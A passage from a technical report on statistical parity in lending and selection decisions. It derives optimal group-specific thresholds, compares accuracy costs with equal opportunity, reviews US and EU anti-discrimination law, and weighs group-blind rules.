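If σ is the standard deviation, the formula gives a crossing at z = 2(μ1 − μ0)/σ0, or a score of 2μ1 − μ0. In the example with means of 40 and 50, which fits the paper's set-up, a single threshold of 60 achieves parity. The claim that equal selection rates require different thresholds is therefore right for most selection rates but wrong at the crossing.

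In the samples, too, a single threshold gives exact parity if some thresholds accept more people from group 1 and others accept more from group 0. Each group has 500 people, so parity means accepting the same number from each. With no ties, raising the threshold past one person changes the difference between the numbers accepted by one, so the difference must reach zero somewhere in between.

This matters less when the means are further apart relative to σ0. If they differ by twice σ0, then z is 4, and only about 3 people in 100,000 score above the crossing point. A sample of 500 would probably contain none of them, and the claim would hold in practice. But Keswani and Celis then increase σ0, which makes the exception more important. With means 10 points apart, the selection rate at the crossing is 2% when σ0 is 10, 16% when it is 20, and 31% when it is 40.

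The trained classifier's selection rates may differ between groups by up to 40 percentage points. With group means of 40 and 50 and standard deviations of 20 and 10, no shared threshold produces a gap of more than 35 points, so any shared threshold would comply.

Liu and colleagues more carefully call group-dependent thresholds "generally inevitable" under some fairness criteria. A lender that wants both parity and accuracy has no particular reason to choose the selection rate where the curves cross, and any other rate strictly between 0 and 1 would require two thresholds.

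## Which pair of thresholds is chosen, and what it costs in accuracy

Statistical parity allows a lender to accept 10% of each group, or 50%, or 90%, and each of these rates has its own pair of thresholds. A lender that cares about accuracy will choose the pair that gives the most correct decisions, which are accepting qualified people and rejecting unqualified ones.

Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed around 60 for qualified people and around 40 for unqualified people, each with a standard deviation of 10. The groups are equally large, but 70% of group 1 is qualified and only 30% of group 0 is. This produces feature bias against group 0, even though qualified people score equally well in both groups. The table shows some pairs of thresholds that satisfy parity. The "marginal person" is someone who scores exactly at the threshold.

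| Share accepted in each group | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Chance that the marginal person is qualified, group 1 | Same, group 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.0 | 52.8 | 96% | 43% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 58.5 | 48.5 | 93% | 24% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 55.1 | 44.9 | 87% | 13% | 76.1% |
| 60% | 51.5 | 41.5 | 76% | 7% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 47.2 | 38.0 | 57% | 4% | 72.5% |

Under parity, a lender that accepts one more person from group 1 must also accept one more from group 0. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the next two people would include 0.93 + 0.24 = 1.17 qualified people on average. Accepting both raises accuracy because more than half of them are expected to be qualified. At 60%, the figure is 0.83, and the lender would do better to accept fewer people. Accuracy is highest at 50%, where the next two people have 87% and 13% chances of being qualified, so exactly one of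 the two is expected to be qualified.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used this reasoning to prove that group-specific thresholds are optimal under parity. They considered a court that detains defendants who seem likely to commit a violent crime, but the same argument applies to a lender. For any common selection rate, the lender does best by selecting the people most likely to be qualified in each group, which means one threshold per group. As the rate rises, each additional person selected from a group is less likely to be qualified, so accuracy has a single peak. The proof assumes that no two people tie and that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs in the population.

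*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) states the balance as a condition on the score thresholds. The lender's expected profit from the marginal person, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, must be zero, so a profit on the marginal person in group 1 offsets a loss on the marginal person in group 0.

### The optimal thresholds

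A Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for finding the best choice under a constraint, gives a formula for the thresholds. Let η1(x) and η0(x) be the probabilities that a person with score x is qualified in group 1 and group 0, and let p1 and p0 be the groups' shares of the population. Accepting someone whose probability is η is correct with probability η, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − η. Acceptance therefore adds η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Compared with rejecting everyone, a rule f, which equals 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, adds

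p1·E1[f·(2η1 − 1)] + p0·E0[f·(2η0 − 1)]

to accuracy, where E1 and E0 are averages over the members of each group. Parity requires E1[f] = E0[f]. The multiplier t puts a price on any gap between these two rates, so the lender now maximizes accuracy minus t(E1[f] − E0[f]). Collecting the terms for each group gives

E1[f·(p1(2η1 − 1) − t)] + E0[f·(p0(2η0 − 1) + t)].

The lender can now decide on each person separately and should accept anyone for whom the expression in the inner brackets is positive. The rule is therefore:

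- accept a member of group 1 if η1(x) > 1/2 + t/(2p1);
- accept a member of group 0 if η0(x) > 1/2 − t/(2p0).

The last step is to choose t so that the two selection rates are equal. The penalty term is then zero for this rule, as it is for every rule that satisfies parity. Since this rule maximizes accuracy minus the penalty, no rule that satisfies parity is more accurate.

These thresholds are on the probability of being qualified, but if that probability rises with the score, each corresponds to a threshold on the score. In the example, p1 and p0 are both 0.5 and t is 0.367, so the probability thresholds are 0.867 and 0.133, and the score thresholds are 55.1 and 44.9.

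Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that the best rule has this shape but did not give a formula for the thresholds. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the two shifts for a lender that trades accuracy against a measure of fairness with weight λ. When their other parameter equals group 1's share of the population, group 1's threshold rises by λp0 and group 0's falls by λp1, which is the same rule with t = 2λp0p1. The lender has to find the right λ by trial. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave the explicit formula, including the value of t for any permitted gap.

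*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) supersedes that report and derives the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a fixed rate of false alarms. One corollary in the paper gives the shift as t/p, which seems to be a misprint because the main theorem gives t/(2p).

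The formula extends to other cases. If wrongly accepting someone has weight c and wrongly rejecting someone has weight 1 − c, the starting point is c instead of 1/2. With more than two groups, each group a has its own multiplier t_a, its threshold is 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), and the multipliers add up to zero. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race and sex.

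### Why the smaller group's threshold moves further

The smaller group's threshold moves further because each shift is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. If group 1 makes up 80% of the population and group 0 20%, the shifts are t/1.6 and t/0.4, so group 0's threshold moves four times as far on the probability scale.

Among 1,000 applicants, 800 would then belong to group 1 and 200 to group 0. To narrow the gap in selection rates by one percentage point, the lender could reject eight more people from group 1 or accept two more from group 0. Each changed decision in group 0 can therefore reduce accuracy by four times as much as one in group 1 for the same total loss.

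With these shares and the same scores as before, the lender would accept about 68% of each group. The probability threshold rises from 50% to 61% in group 1 and falls from 50% to 4% in group 0. The score threshold rises from 45.8 to 48.1 in group 1 and falls from 54.2 to 38.7 in group 0, so the ratio of four between the two changes does not hold on the score scale.

Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 81%, a smaller loss than with groups of equal size. Almost all of the loss is in group 0, where accuracy falls from 86% to 61%, while accuracy in group 1 falls by less than one point. Most of the errors in group 0 are loans to unqualified people. Whether such a loan benefits the borrower depends on what happens when they can't repay it, which accuracy does not measure.

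### Tolerating a gap

If the lender only has to keep the gap in selection rates within some tolerance, the formula stays the same but t is smaller. When the most accurate thresholds already comply, t is zero. Otherwise the lender uses the smallest t that brings the gap down to the tolerance. With groups of equal size, the example gives:

| Largest gap allowed, in percentage points | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Accuracy |
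|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 76.1% |
| 10 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 79.5% |
| 20 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 82.5% |
| 30 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 84.6% |
| No limit (the gap is 46) | 45.8 | 54.2 | 86.1% |

Narrowing the gap from 46 points to 30 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, while narrowing it from 10 to zero lowers accuracy by 3.4. Menon and Williamson prove that, in general, each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last, as do Zeng and colleagues. The multiplier t is the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap narrows. It is 0.367 under exact parity, so allowing a gap of one percentage point would raise accuracy by about 0.37 points.

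### Finding the thresholds from data

A single number, t, determines both thresholds, so a lender can search over t instead of over all pairs of thresholds. Group 1's selection rate minus group 0's never increases as t rises, so the lender can find t by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the example, t must lie between 0 and 0.5. At 0.25, group 1's selection rate is still 21 points above group 0's, so t must be higher. At 0.375, it is 2 points below group 0's, so t must be lower. A few more steps give 0.367.

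In a 2022 report, Zeng and colleagues turn this into a two-stage procedure. The lender first estimates each person's probability of being qualified, using any standard method, and then searches for t. To change the tolerance, the lender only has to repeat the search.

With limited data, the lender can make mistakes at both stages. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, work out how small the resulting loss can be in the worst case. Their measure of loss includes a penalty for exceeding the permitted gap. For a sample of n people, no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than a constant times

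n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The first term comes from estimating the probabilities and the second from estimating the thresholds. d is the number of features, β measures how smoothly the probability of being qualified varies with them, and γ is larger when fewer people are close to the thresholds. When few people are near a threshold, moving it hardly changes the selection rate, so it is hard to estimate from the data where the threshold should be. The second term disappears if the most accurate rule already keeps the gap within the tolerance.

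In large samples, the second term is larger only if γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β). The paper also assumes that γβ is at most d. For a lender that uses a single score (d = 1), both conditions can hold only if β is below 1/2, which would mean that the probability of repayment varies very unevenly with the score. Finding the thresholds should therefore not be the main difficulty for ordinary credit scores.

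Zeng and colleagues also give a method that achieves the best possible rate. On the Adult data, a standard set of American census records, it was 80.8% accurate with a permitted gap of 14 percentage points and 79.1% accurate with no permitted gap. The actual gap in the latter case averaged 0.8 points, so a rule designed for exact parity will usually miss it slightly on new data.

### When parity reverses the thresholds

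Without parity, a lender that knows each applicant's group would be most accurate with a threshold of 54.2 for group 0 and 45.8 for group 1. The thresholds differ because, at the same score, an applicant from the group with fewer qualified people is less likely to be qualified. At a score of 50, a member of group 1 has a 70% chance of being qualified, compared with 30% for a member of group 0. To reach a 50% chance, a member of group 0 needs 8.5 more points than a member of group 1.

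Parity reverses this order, with thresholds of 55.1 for group 1 and 44.9 for group 0. For 1,000 people in each group, the results are as follows:

| | Most accurate thresholds | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: qualified people accepted, out of 700 | 646 | 481 |
| Group 1: unqualified people accepted, out of 300 | 85 | 20 |
| Group 0: qualified people accepted, out of 300 | 215 | 281 |
| Group 0: unqualified people accepted, out of 700 | 54 | 219 |

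Under parity, the lender gives loans to another 66 qualified people in group 0, but also to another 165 unqualified ones. In group 1, it turns away another 165 qualified people and another 65 unqualified ones. Accuracy falls from 86% to 76%.

In the earlier case, by contrast, where the score is too low for group 0, the most accurate thresholds already satisfy parity, so t is zero and parity does not reduce accuracy. The same gap in average scores can occur with or without a loss of accuracy. In the present example, the averages are 54 and 46, a gap of 8 points. If the groups were equally qualified and the score were 8 points too low for everyone in group 0, the gap would be the same, but parity would not reduce accuracy.

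Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, give conditions under which the most accurate group-aware rule is already fair. For scores with normal distributions, three things must match across the groups:

- the ratio of qualified to unqualified people;
- the distance between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people, measured in standard deviations;
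- the ratio of the two standard deviations.

If all three match between the groups, the most accurate rule satisfies parity and equal opportunity, regardless of how much weight each kind of error gets. A constant measurement error leaves all three unchanged. The example with 70% and 30% qualified fails only the first condition, and that alone makes parity reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points.

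How parity affects accuracy therefore depends on what causes the feature bias. Lowering group 0's thresholds corrects an error, and can make decisions more accurate, to the extent that the group's scores are too low. But insofar as fewer members of group 0 are qualified, parity makes the lender accept people who probably won't repay and reject people who probably would.

### Comparison with equal opportunity

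Equal opportunity, which requires the lender to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, reduces accuracy much less than statistical parity in this example. Qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so any single threshold satisfies it, and the most accurate one is 50.

| Rule | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Share accepted, groups 1 and 0 | Share of qualified people accepted, groups 1 and 0 | Accuracy |
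|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 45.8 | 54.2 | 73% and 27% | 92% and 72% | 86.1% |
| Equal opportunity | 50 | 50 | 64% and 36% | 84% and 84% | 84.1% |
| Parity | 55.1 | 44.9 | 50% and 50% | 69% and 94% | 76.1% |

The threshold of 50 is also the most accurate one for a lender who doesn't know anyone's group. Compared with that lender, equal opportunity loses no accuracy and parity loses 8 points. Hardt and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which a feature such as a driving record is related to group membership only through the outcome. They consider it intuitively fair to use this feature alone. The most accurate rule also adjusts for the group, which they write seems in a sense to be "profiling".

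When group 0's scores are too low by a constant amount, equal opportunity requires the same separate thresholds as parity. It reduces accuracy if qualified members of group 0 score lower for reasons that also make them harder to distinguish from unqualified people.

### Measured costs in lending and bail

Hardt and colleagues used the 2003 credit scores to compare these rules across four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means a bad loan loses about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. Their graph shows that each group's equal opportunity threshold lies between its most profitable threshold and its parity threshold. The table gives profits as a share of what the lender could earn by choosing the most profitable threshold for each group.

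| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds (qualified and unqualified people each have equal acceptance rates across groups) | 80.2% |
| Parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people had a much harder time getting a loan than others under the most profitable thresholds or a single threshold for everyone. Under parity they had an easier time than others, as in the example with 70% and 30% qualified. This fits the evidence that these scores do not generally understate Black borrowers' creditworthiness.

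A 30% loss of profit and a 10-point loss of accuracy are measured on different scales, which partly explains why the first sounds much worse. A lender that rejects everyone earns nothing, but in the example it would be right half the time. If a good loan in the example earned as much as a bad one loses, parity would keep 72% of the maximum profit and equal opportunity would keep 94%. These figures are similar to the credit-score results only by coincidence, since other assumptions would give different figures.

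Hardt and colleagues also calculate profit in a stylized way. They count a person as a defaulter if any account falls seriously behind. At a credit score of 620, this happens to 18% of people, but only about 2% default on a particular new loan. The results are therefore best read as an early demonstration that parity can be expensive, not as an estimate of its cost to lenders today.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect of statistical parity in a setting where selection harms the person selected. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them before trial. A single threshold on the estimated risk of violent crime would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under parity, 17% of the people detained would be defendants whom the single threshold would release, and an equal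 number of higher-risk defendants would go free. The researchers estimate that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

That estimate depends on the labels, because the data record arrests for violent crime, not the crimes themselves. If the police were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same act, part of the measured difference in risk would be an error, and the true loss from parity would be lower than 9%. More generally, if the recorded outcomes are biased against group 0, some of the measured loss of accuracy under parity comes from decisions that disagree with incorrect labels.

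## Whether thresholds may differ, and rules that cannot see the group

With thresholds of 55.1 for group 1 and 44.9 for group 0, a lender turns down a member of group 1 who scores 50 and accepts a member of group 0 with the same score. Critics of parity call this unequal treatment. Its defenders reply that a single threshold is also unequal if the same score means different things in the two groups. The strength of each argument depends largely on what caused the feature bias.

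### Equal scores and equal risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that institutions should usually treat people who pose the same risk alike, whatever their group. Their argument starts from the costs and benefits of a single decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns b and a default loses c. A loan to someone who repays with probability η has an expected value of ηb − (1 − η)c, which is positive when

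η > c / (b + c).

For the lender in Hardt and colleagues' study, this threshold was 82%. The formula does not include the group, so if b and c are the same for everyone, a lender with a different threshold for each group must be refusing some loans it expects to gain from or making some it expects to lose on.

The argument is most persuasive when the people selected are the ones who gain or lose from the decision. In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues use the example of diabetes screening, with risk estimates for about 15,000 American adults. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% means screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test,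 and some white Americans would have a test they did not need. Because there is no shortage of tests, these losses would not benefit anyone else.

Parity does not always favour a disadvantaged group, either, because it sets the higher threshold for whichever group has the higher scores, even when a high score is a sign of need. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a similar point about equal false positive rates, a criterion that compares only people who turn out not to have the predicted outcome. Its example is a hypothetical cash grant for defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalize the false positive rates, the authorities would have to require a much higher risk score from Black defendants than from white defendants for the grant.

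When a risk score ignores group membership, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without considering their sex. In data from Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that detained everyone with a score of seven or more would therefore detain women at a lower risk than men. Similarly, a diabetes model that leaves out race understates the risk for Asian patients. At its nominal threshold of 1.5%, the actual risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. To treat equal risks equally, an institution with such a score needs either separate thresholds or a score that takes the group into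 account.

### What each side has to assume

The reply to the critics of parity is strongest when the score understates group 0's creditworthiness. In the earlier example, the score is 10 points too low for group 0, so a threshold of 50 for group 0 represents the same creditworthiness as a threshold of 60 for the other group. Under a single threshold, members of group 0 would have to be more creditworthy to qualify.

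Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this kind of case. They use "feature bias" more narrowly than this report does, to mean errors in measuring the features. In their example, a Black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but the police have arrested the Black defendant more often. A model that uses arrest counts but not race wrongly rates him as the greater risk. If the model also uses race, it can learn to give his drug arrests less weight, as long as the outcomes in its training data are accurate.

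Both sides would therefore lower group 0's score threshold to correct a measurement error. They disagree about the other causes of feature bias:

| Cause of the feature bias | Group 0's score threshold under equal risk, compared with group 1's | Same, under parity |
|---|---|---|
| The score understates group 0 | Lower | Lower |
| Fewer members of group 0 are qualified | Higher | Lower |
| The features stand in for the group | The same | Lower |

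American credit scores resemble the second row, since Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score. The equal-risk principle would therefore require a higher credit score from Black applicants. A lender that applies one cut-off to everyone needs a reason other than equal risk for ignoring race. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the legal, political and social benefits of ignoring race can outweigh the drawbacks. In medicine, for instance, separate risk estimates might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races.

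Where the difference in qualifications is real, a defender of parity needs a further premise, such as that the difference results from injustice and the lender ought to help correct it. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination, but they deny that this makes the risk estimates inaccurate or that altering the estimates to satisfy parity would lead to better policy.

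They do allow separate thresholds for other reasons. Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, a diverse student body may benefit all its students, and different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But the right difference between the thresholds depends on how much good it does, and it would equalize selection rates only by coincidence.

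The weakest assumption on the equal-risk side is that the recorded outcomes are correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels, such as arrest records that reflect uneven policing, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". An essay from the University of Windsor goes further and argues that any supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on which outcome one chooses to predict. This objection is strong where the outcome is an arrest or a supervisor's rating, but weaker in lending, where a missed payment is close to what the lender wants to predict.

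### Employment tests and the ban on separate cut-offs

American employers may not use race-specific thresholds on an employment test, even to achieve parity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids them to adjust scores or use different cut-off scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

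The ban was a response to the scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that public employment offices used when referring job seekers to employers. In the 1980s many offices converted each raw score into a percentile within the person's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else). In the notation used here, they replaced a score x with F0(x) or F1(x). If an employer took everyone above the 70th percentile, its single cut-off on the reported scores corresponded to a different raw-score cut-off for each group. It accepted about 30% of each group, so within-group scoring produced statistical parity with a single cut-off.

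In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the practice as racial discrimination. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the test in 1989 and recommended that score adjustments continue. Its main reason was that the test predicted job performance only moderately well, so employers using a single ranking would turn away a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white workers. This argument supports something close to equal opportunity, since it compares people who could do the job. Congress nevertheless banned the adjustments in 1991.

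The scope of the ban was unclear at first. Wisconsin's expanded certification procedure added members of under-represented groups to the list of candidates a hiring manager could consider. In *80 Op. Att'y Gen. 264* (1992), the Wisconsin Attorney General concluded that section 106 did not forbid this. The opinion quoted Senator Edward Kennedy, who had described a cut-off as the minimum passing score needed to be considered. On this reading, a state had to use the same pass mark for everyone but could still consider lower-ranked candidates from some groups, as long as they had passed.

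*Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline that summarizes a 1994 review of score adjustment, suggests another exception, under which an employer may consider group membership if doing so makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact. That would cover a score that is 10 points too low for group 0. However, the statute contains no such exception, and an employer that relied on one would take a considerable legal risk.

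Title VII also restricts single cut-offs. If a test disproportionately excludes one group, which lawyers call disparate impact, the employer must show that the test is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The four-fifths guideline helps identify such cases, but it does not oblige employers to equalize selection rates. Title VII states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance.

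A United States District Court applied the rule to a test that the Delaware State Police used from 1992 to 1998. The police had to show that their cut-off measured the minimum qualifications necessary for the job. An employer that cannot show this can lower the cut-off for everyone or find a better test, but it cannot lower the cut-off for one group. In the earlier example with mean scores of 50 and 60, an employer with a single cut-off would have to accept at least 86% of applicants to satisfy the four-fifths guideline.

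The federal government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Title VII's disparate-impact provision remains law, so workers can still sue their employers under it.

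### Fitness tests, credit and European law

Courts have been more willing to accept different standards for men and women in fitness tests. Sauls, in *The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, describes a police manager who requires new female officers to run two miles in under 20 minutes and new male officers in under 18½ minutes, because research indicates that these times reflect the same level of fitness.

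A federal appeals court considered a similar policy in Bauer v. Lynch (2016). The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and Jay Bauer failed with 29. The court held that an employer may use different standards that reflect physiological differences between men and women, as long as the standards impose an equal burden of compliance and require the same level of fitness.

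As in the earlier argument about measurement, the number of push-ups is a biased score for fitness, and the two standards correct for the bias. This reasoning does not apply when the job itself requires push-ups, because then the raw number matters. It also offers little support for race-specific cut-offs, because the court relied on physical differences between men and women.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits credit discrimination by race or sex, and its implementing regulation bars lenders from considering either when evaluating an applicant. This rules out both a lower threshold for Black applicants and the higher one that an equal-risk standard would imply. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not even ask about an applicant's race. Special-purpose programmes that serve disadvantaged groups are an exception. In November 2025 the Consumer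 Financial Protection Bureau proposed to restrict these programmes and to declare that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

A developer cannot check for bias against a group without knowing who belongs to it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The permission does not settle whether a developer may set a different threshold for each ethnic group, which remains a question for discrimination law.

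### Achieving parity without seeing the group

Such laws give institutions a reason to look for group-blind rules that still produce equal selection rates. Under feature bias, no sensible rule based on the score alone can do this. But an institution with other information about applicants can favour characteristics more common in group 0. Lipton and colleagues study methods that use group membership to train the classifier but not to decide on applicants.

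In the same example, each group has 1,000 people, and the lender wants to accept 30% of both. The lender cannot use group membership but knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the north. Within each group, scores have the same distribution in both districts.

The lender can achieve parity with a threshold of 68.8 in the north and 53.4 in the south. These are 15.4 points apart, while the group-specific thresholds of 65.2 and 55.2 are 10 points apart. The lender needs a larger difference because the district is an imperfect guide to the group. The table shows how many people the lender accepts under each rule.

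| | Single threshold of 60.9 | Thresholds by group | Thresholds by district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, south (800 people) | 110 | 240 | 294 |
| Group 0, north (200 people) | 28 | 60 | 6 |
| Group 1, south (200 people) | 93 | 60 | 149 |
| Group 1, north (800 people) | 371 | 240 | 151 |

Both parity rules accept 300 people from each group, but not the same people. Under the district rule, 22 members of group 0 in the north lose loans they would have received with a single threshold, and 56 more members of group 1 in the south get loans. The district rule rejects a northern member of group 0 who scores 65 but accepts a southern member of the same group who scores 54.

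If the other information predicts group membership poorly, parity may be impossible. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 lived in the north. Then no pair of district thresholds would let the lender accept 30% of each group. Even if the lender rejected everyone in the north and accepted 30% of group 1, it would accept only 22% of group 0.

### The best group-blind rule

Zeng and colleagues derive the most accurate group-blind rule under parity. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x is qualified, and g(x) the probability that such a person belongs to group 1. The rule accepts the person if

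η(x) > 1/2 + (t/2) · [g(x)/p1 − (1 − g(x))/p0],

where p1 and p0 are again the groups' shares of the population and t is the number that makes the selection rates equal. If the features reveal everyone's group, g(x) is always 1 or 0, and the formula gives the group-specific thresholds from the previous section. If the features say nothing about the group, g(x) equals p1 for everyone, the expression in brackets is zero, and there is no adjustment. In between, the bar depends on how much a person looks like a member of group 1.

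With groups of equal size, the bar simplifies to 1/2 + t(2g(x) − 1). Suppose t is 0.2 and two members of group 0 apply. The first has a 60% chance of being qualified, but their features suggest a 90% chance that they belong to group 1, so their bar is 66% and the rule rejects them. The second has only a 40% chance of being qualified, but the rule accepts them because their features suggest just a 10% chance of belonging to group 1, which lowers their bar to 34%.

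Divol and Gaucher show that the same thing happens when an institution predicts a number, such as a salary, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. The best group-blind prediction under parity depends on the best unconstrained prediction and on an estimate of the person's group. They conclude that the rule indirectly treats people differently by group and can disadvantage highly qualified members of a protected group.

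The paper also finds that a lender using the best group-blind rule under parity may, when it becomes stricter, accept someone it would have rejected under a more lenient policy. This would be hard to explain to the applicant. Without a parity constraint, a lender that becomes stricter accepts only people it would have accepted before.

### Who gains and who loses in experiments

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate these effects with simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. Employers had hired on work experience alone, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected past hiring but was greater for women on average. A group-blind method that aimed for parity almost equalized the hiring rates, partly by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom employers would previously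 have hired, and it helped some long-haired men with less experience.

Hair length is an artificial example, but the researchers found a similar pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The real admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and field of interest, predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the method tended to help applicants who resembled women on these features and to harm those who resembled men. Of the 43 applicants it newly rejected, 5 were women.

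*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the method therefore favours applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to work on machine learning is then at a disadvantage because few women have done so before her. The paper warns that such a rule could reinforce the injustice it was meant to reduce.

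Group-blind rules also tend to be less accurate. Lipton and colleagues prove that a group-blind rule is less accurate than group-specific thresholds with the same selection rates, unless it makes the same decisions. In the admissions data, women's selection rate was 71.4% of men's without any correction. The group-blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Thresholds by sex reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with an accuracy loss of less than 1%.

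The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets without adding bias. The table gives the selection rate of the protected group as a percentage of the other group's rate, so 100% is parity.

| What the classifier predicts | Protected characteristic | No correction | Group-blind method | Group thresholds with the same accuracy as the group-blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
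| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The group-blind method came close to parity only in the marketing data. On credit card default it moved slightly further from parity, and accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Some of these failures arise because this particular method relies on an approximation. A better method might come closer to Zeng and colleagues' formula, but no group-blind method can avoid the theoretical disadvantage.

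With group-specific thresholds, an institution can also protect individual members of group 0 by requiring that everyone in that group whom it would have accepted without the parity rule is still accepted. The best decision rule under this requirement still has one threshold per group. Lipton and colleagues add that policymakers can more easily debate two thresholds than the settings of a training method. For these reasons, group-specific thresholds seem better than a group-blind rule for anyone who has already decided to pursue parity. The law often pushes institutions toward group-blind rules, although it is not certain that these are legally safer. Lipton and colleagues argue that if the features reveal group membership, a group-blind rule should be just as suspect as one that uses membership openly.

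People who use a classifier may still know a person's group even if the classifier isn't given it. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, consider a judge who sees both a defendant's group and the output of a classifier with equal error rates across groups. They prove that in some cases a judge who wants to make the best decision will treat the groups differently, unless the groups reoffend at nearly the same rate or the features predict reoffending perfectly.

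Parity gives decision-makers a similar incentive. In the earlier example, where 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 are qualified, 96% of the people accepted from group 1 under parity are qualified, compared with 56% from group 0. A loan officer who knows this and can see each applicant's group has a financial reason to overrule some acceptances in group 0.

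## How much effort each group needs under the two kinds of threshold

In the example with twenty applicants, a single threshold of 60 gives group 0 a burden of 14.5 points per person and group 1 a burden of 5.5. With the parity thresholds of 55 and 70, the burden is 11 points in both groups. The burdens match because each member of group 0 scores 15 points less than the corresponding member of group 1. If one group's scores were more spread out, the burdens would generally differ even with equal selection rates.

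### Burden as an area

Suppose that each point costs one unit of effort. Someone who scores 57 and faces a threshold of 60 has to climb from 57 to 58, from 58 to 59 and from 59 to 60. Everyone who starts below a given level has to pass it on the way to the threshold, and F(x) is the share of the group that starts below level x. Adding up these shares over all levels below the threshold t gives the group's burden:

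B(t) = ∫ F(x) dx, for x from the bottom of the scale to t.

This is the area under the group's cumulative curve to the left of the threshold. In the group of ten, F is 0.1 between scores of 20 and 30, which contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. The later steps up to 60 contribute 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 points, bringing the total to 14.5.

For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the area is

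B(t) = σ[zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (t − μ)/σ,

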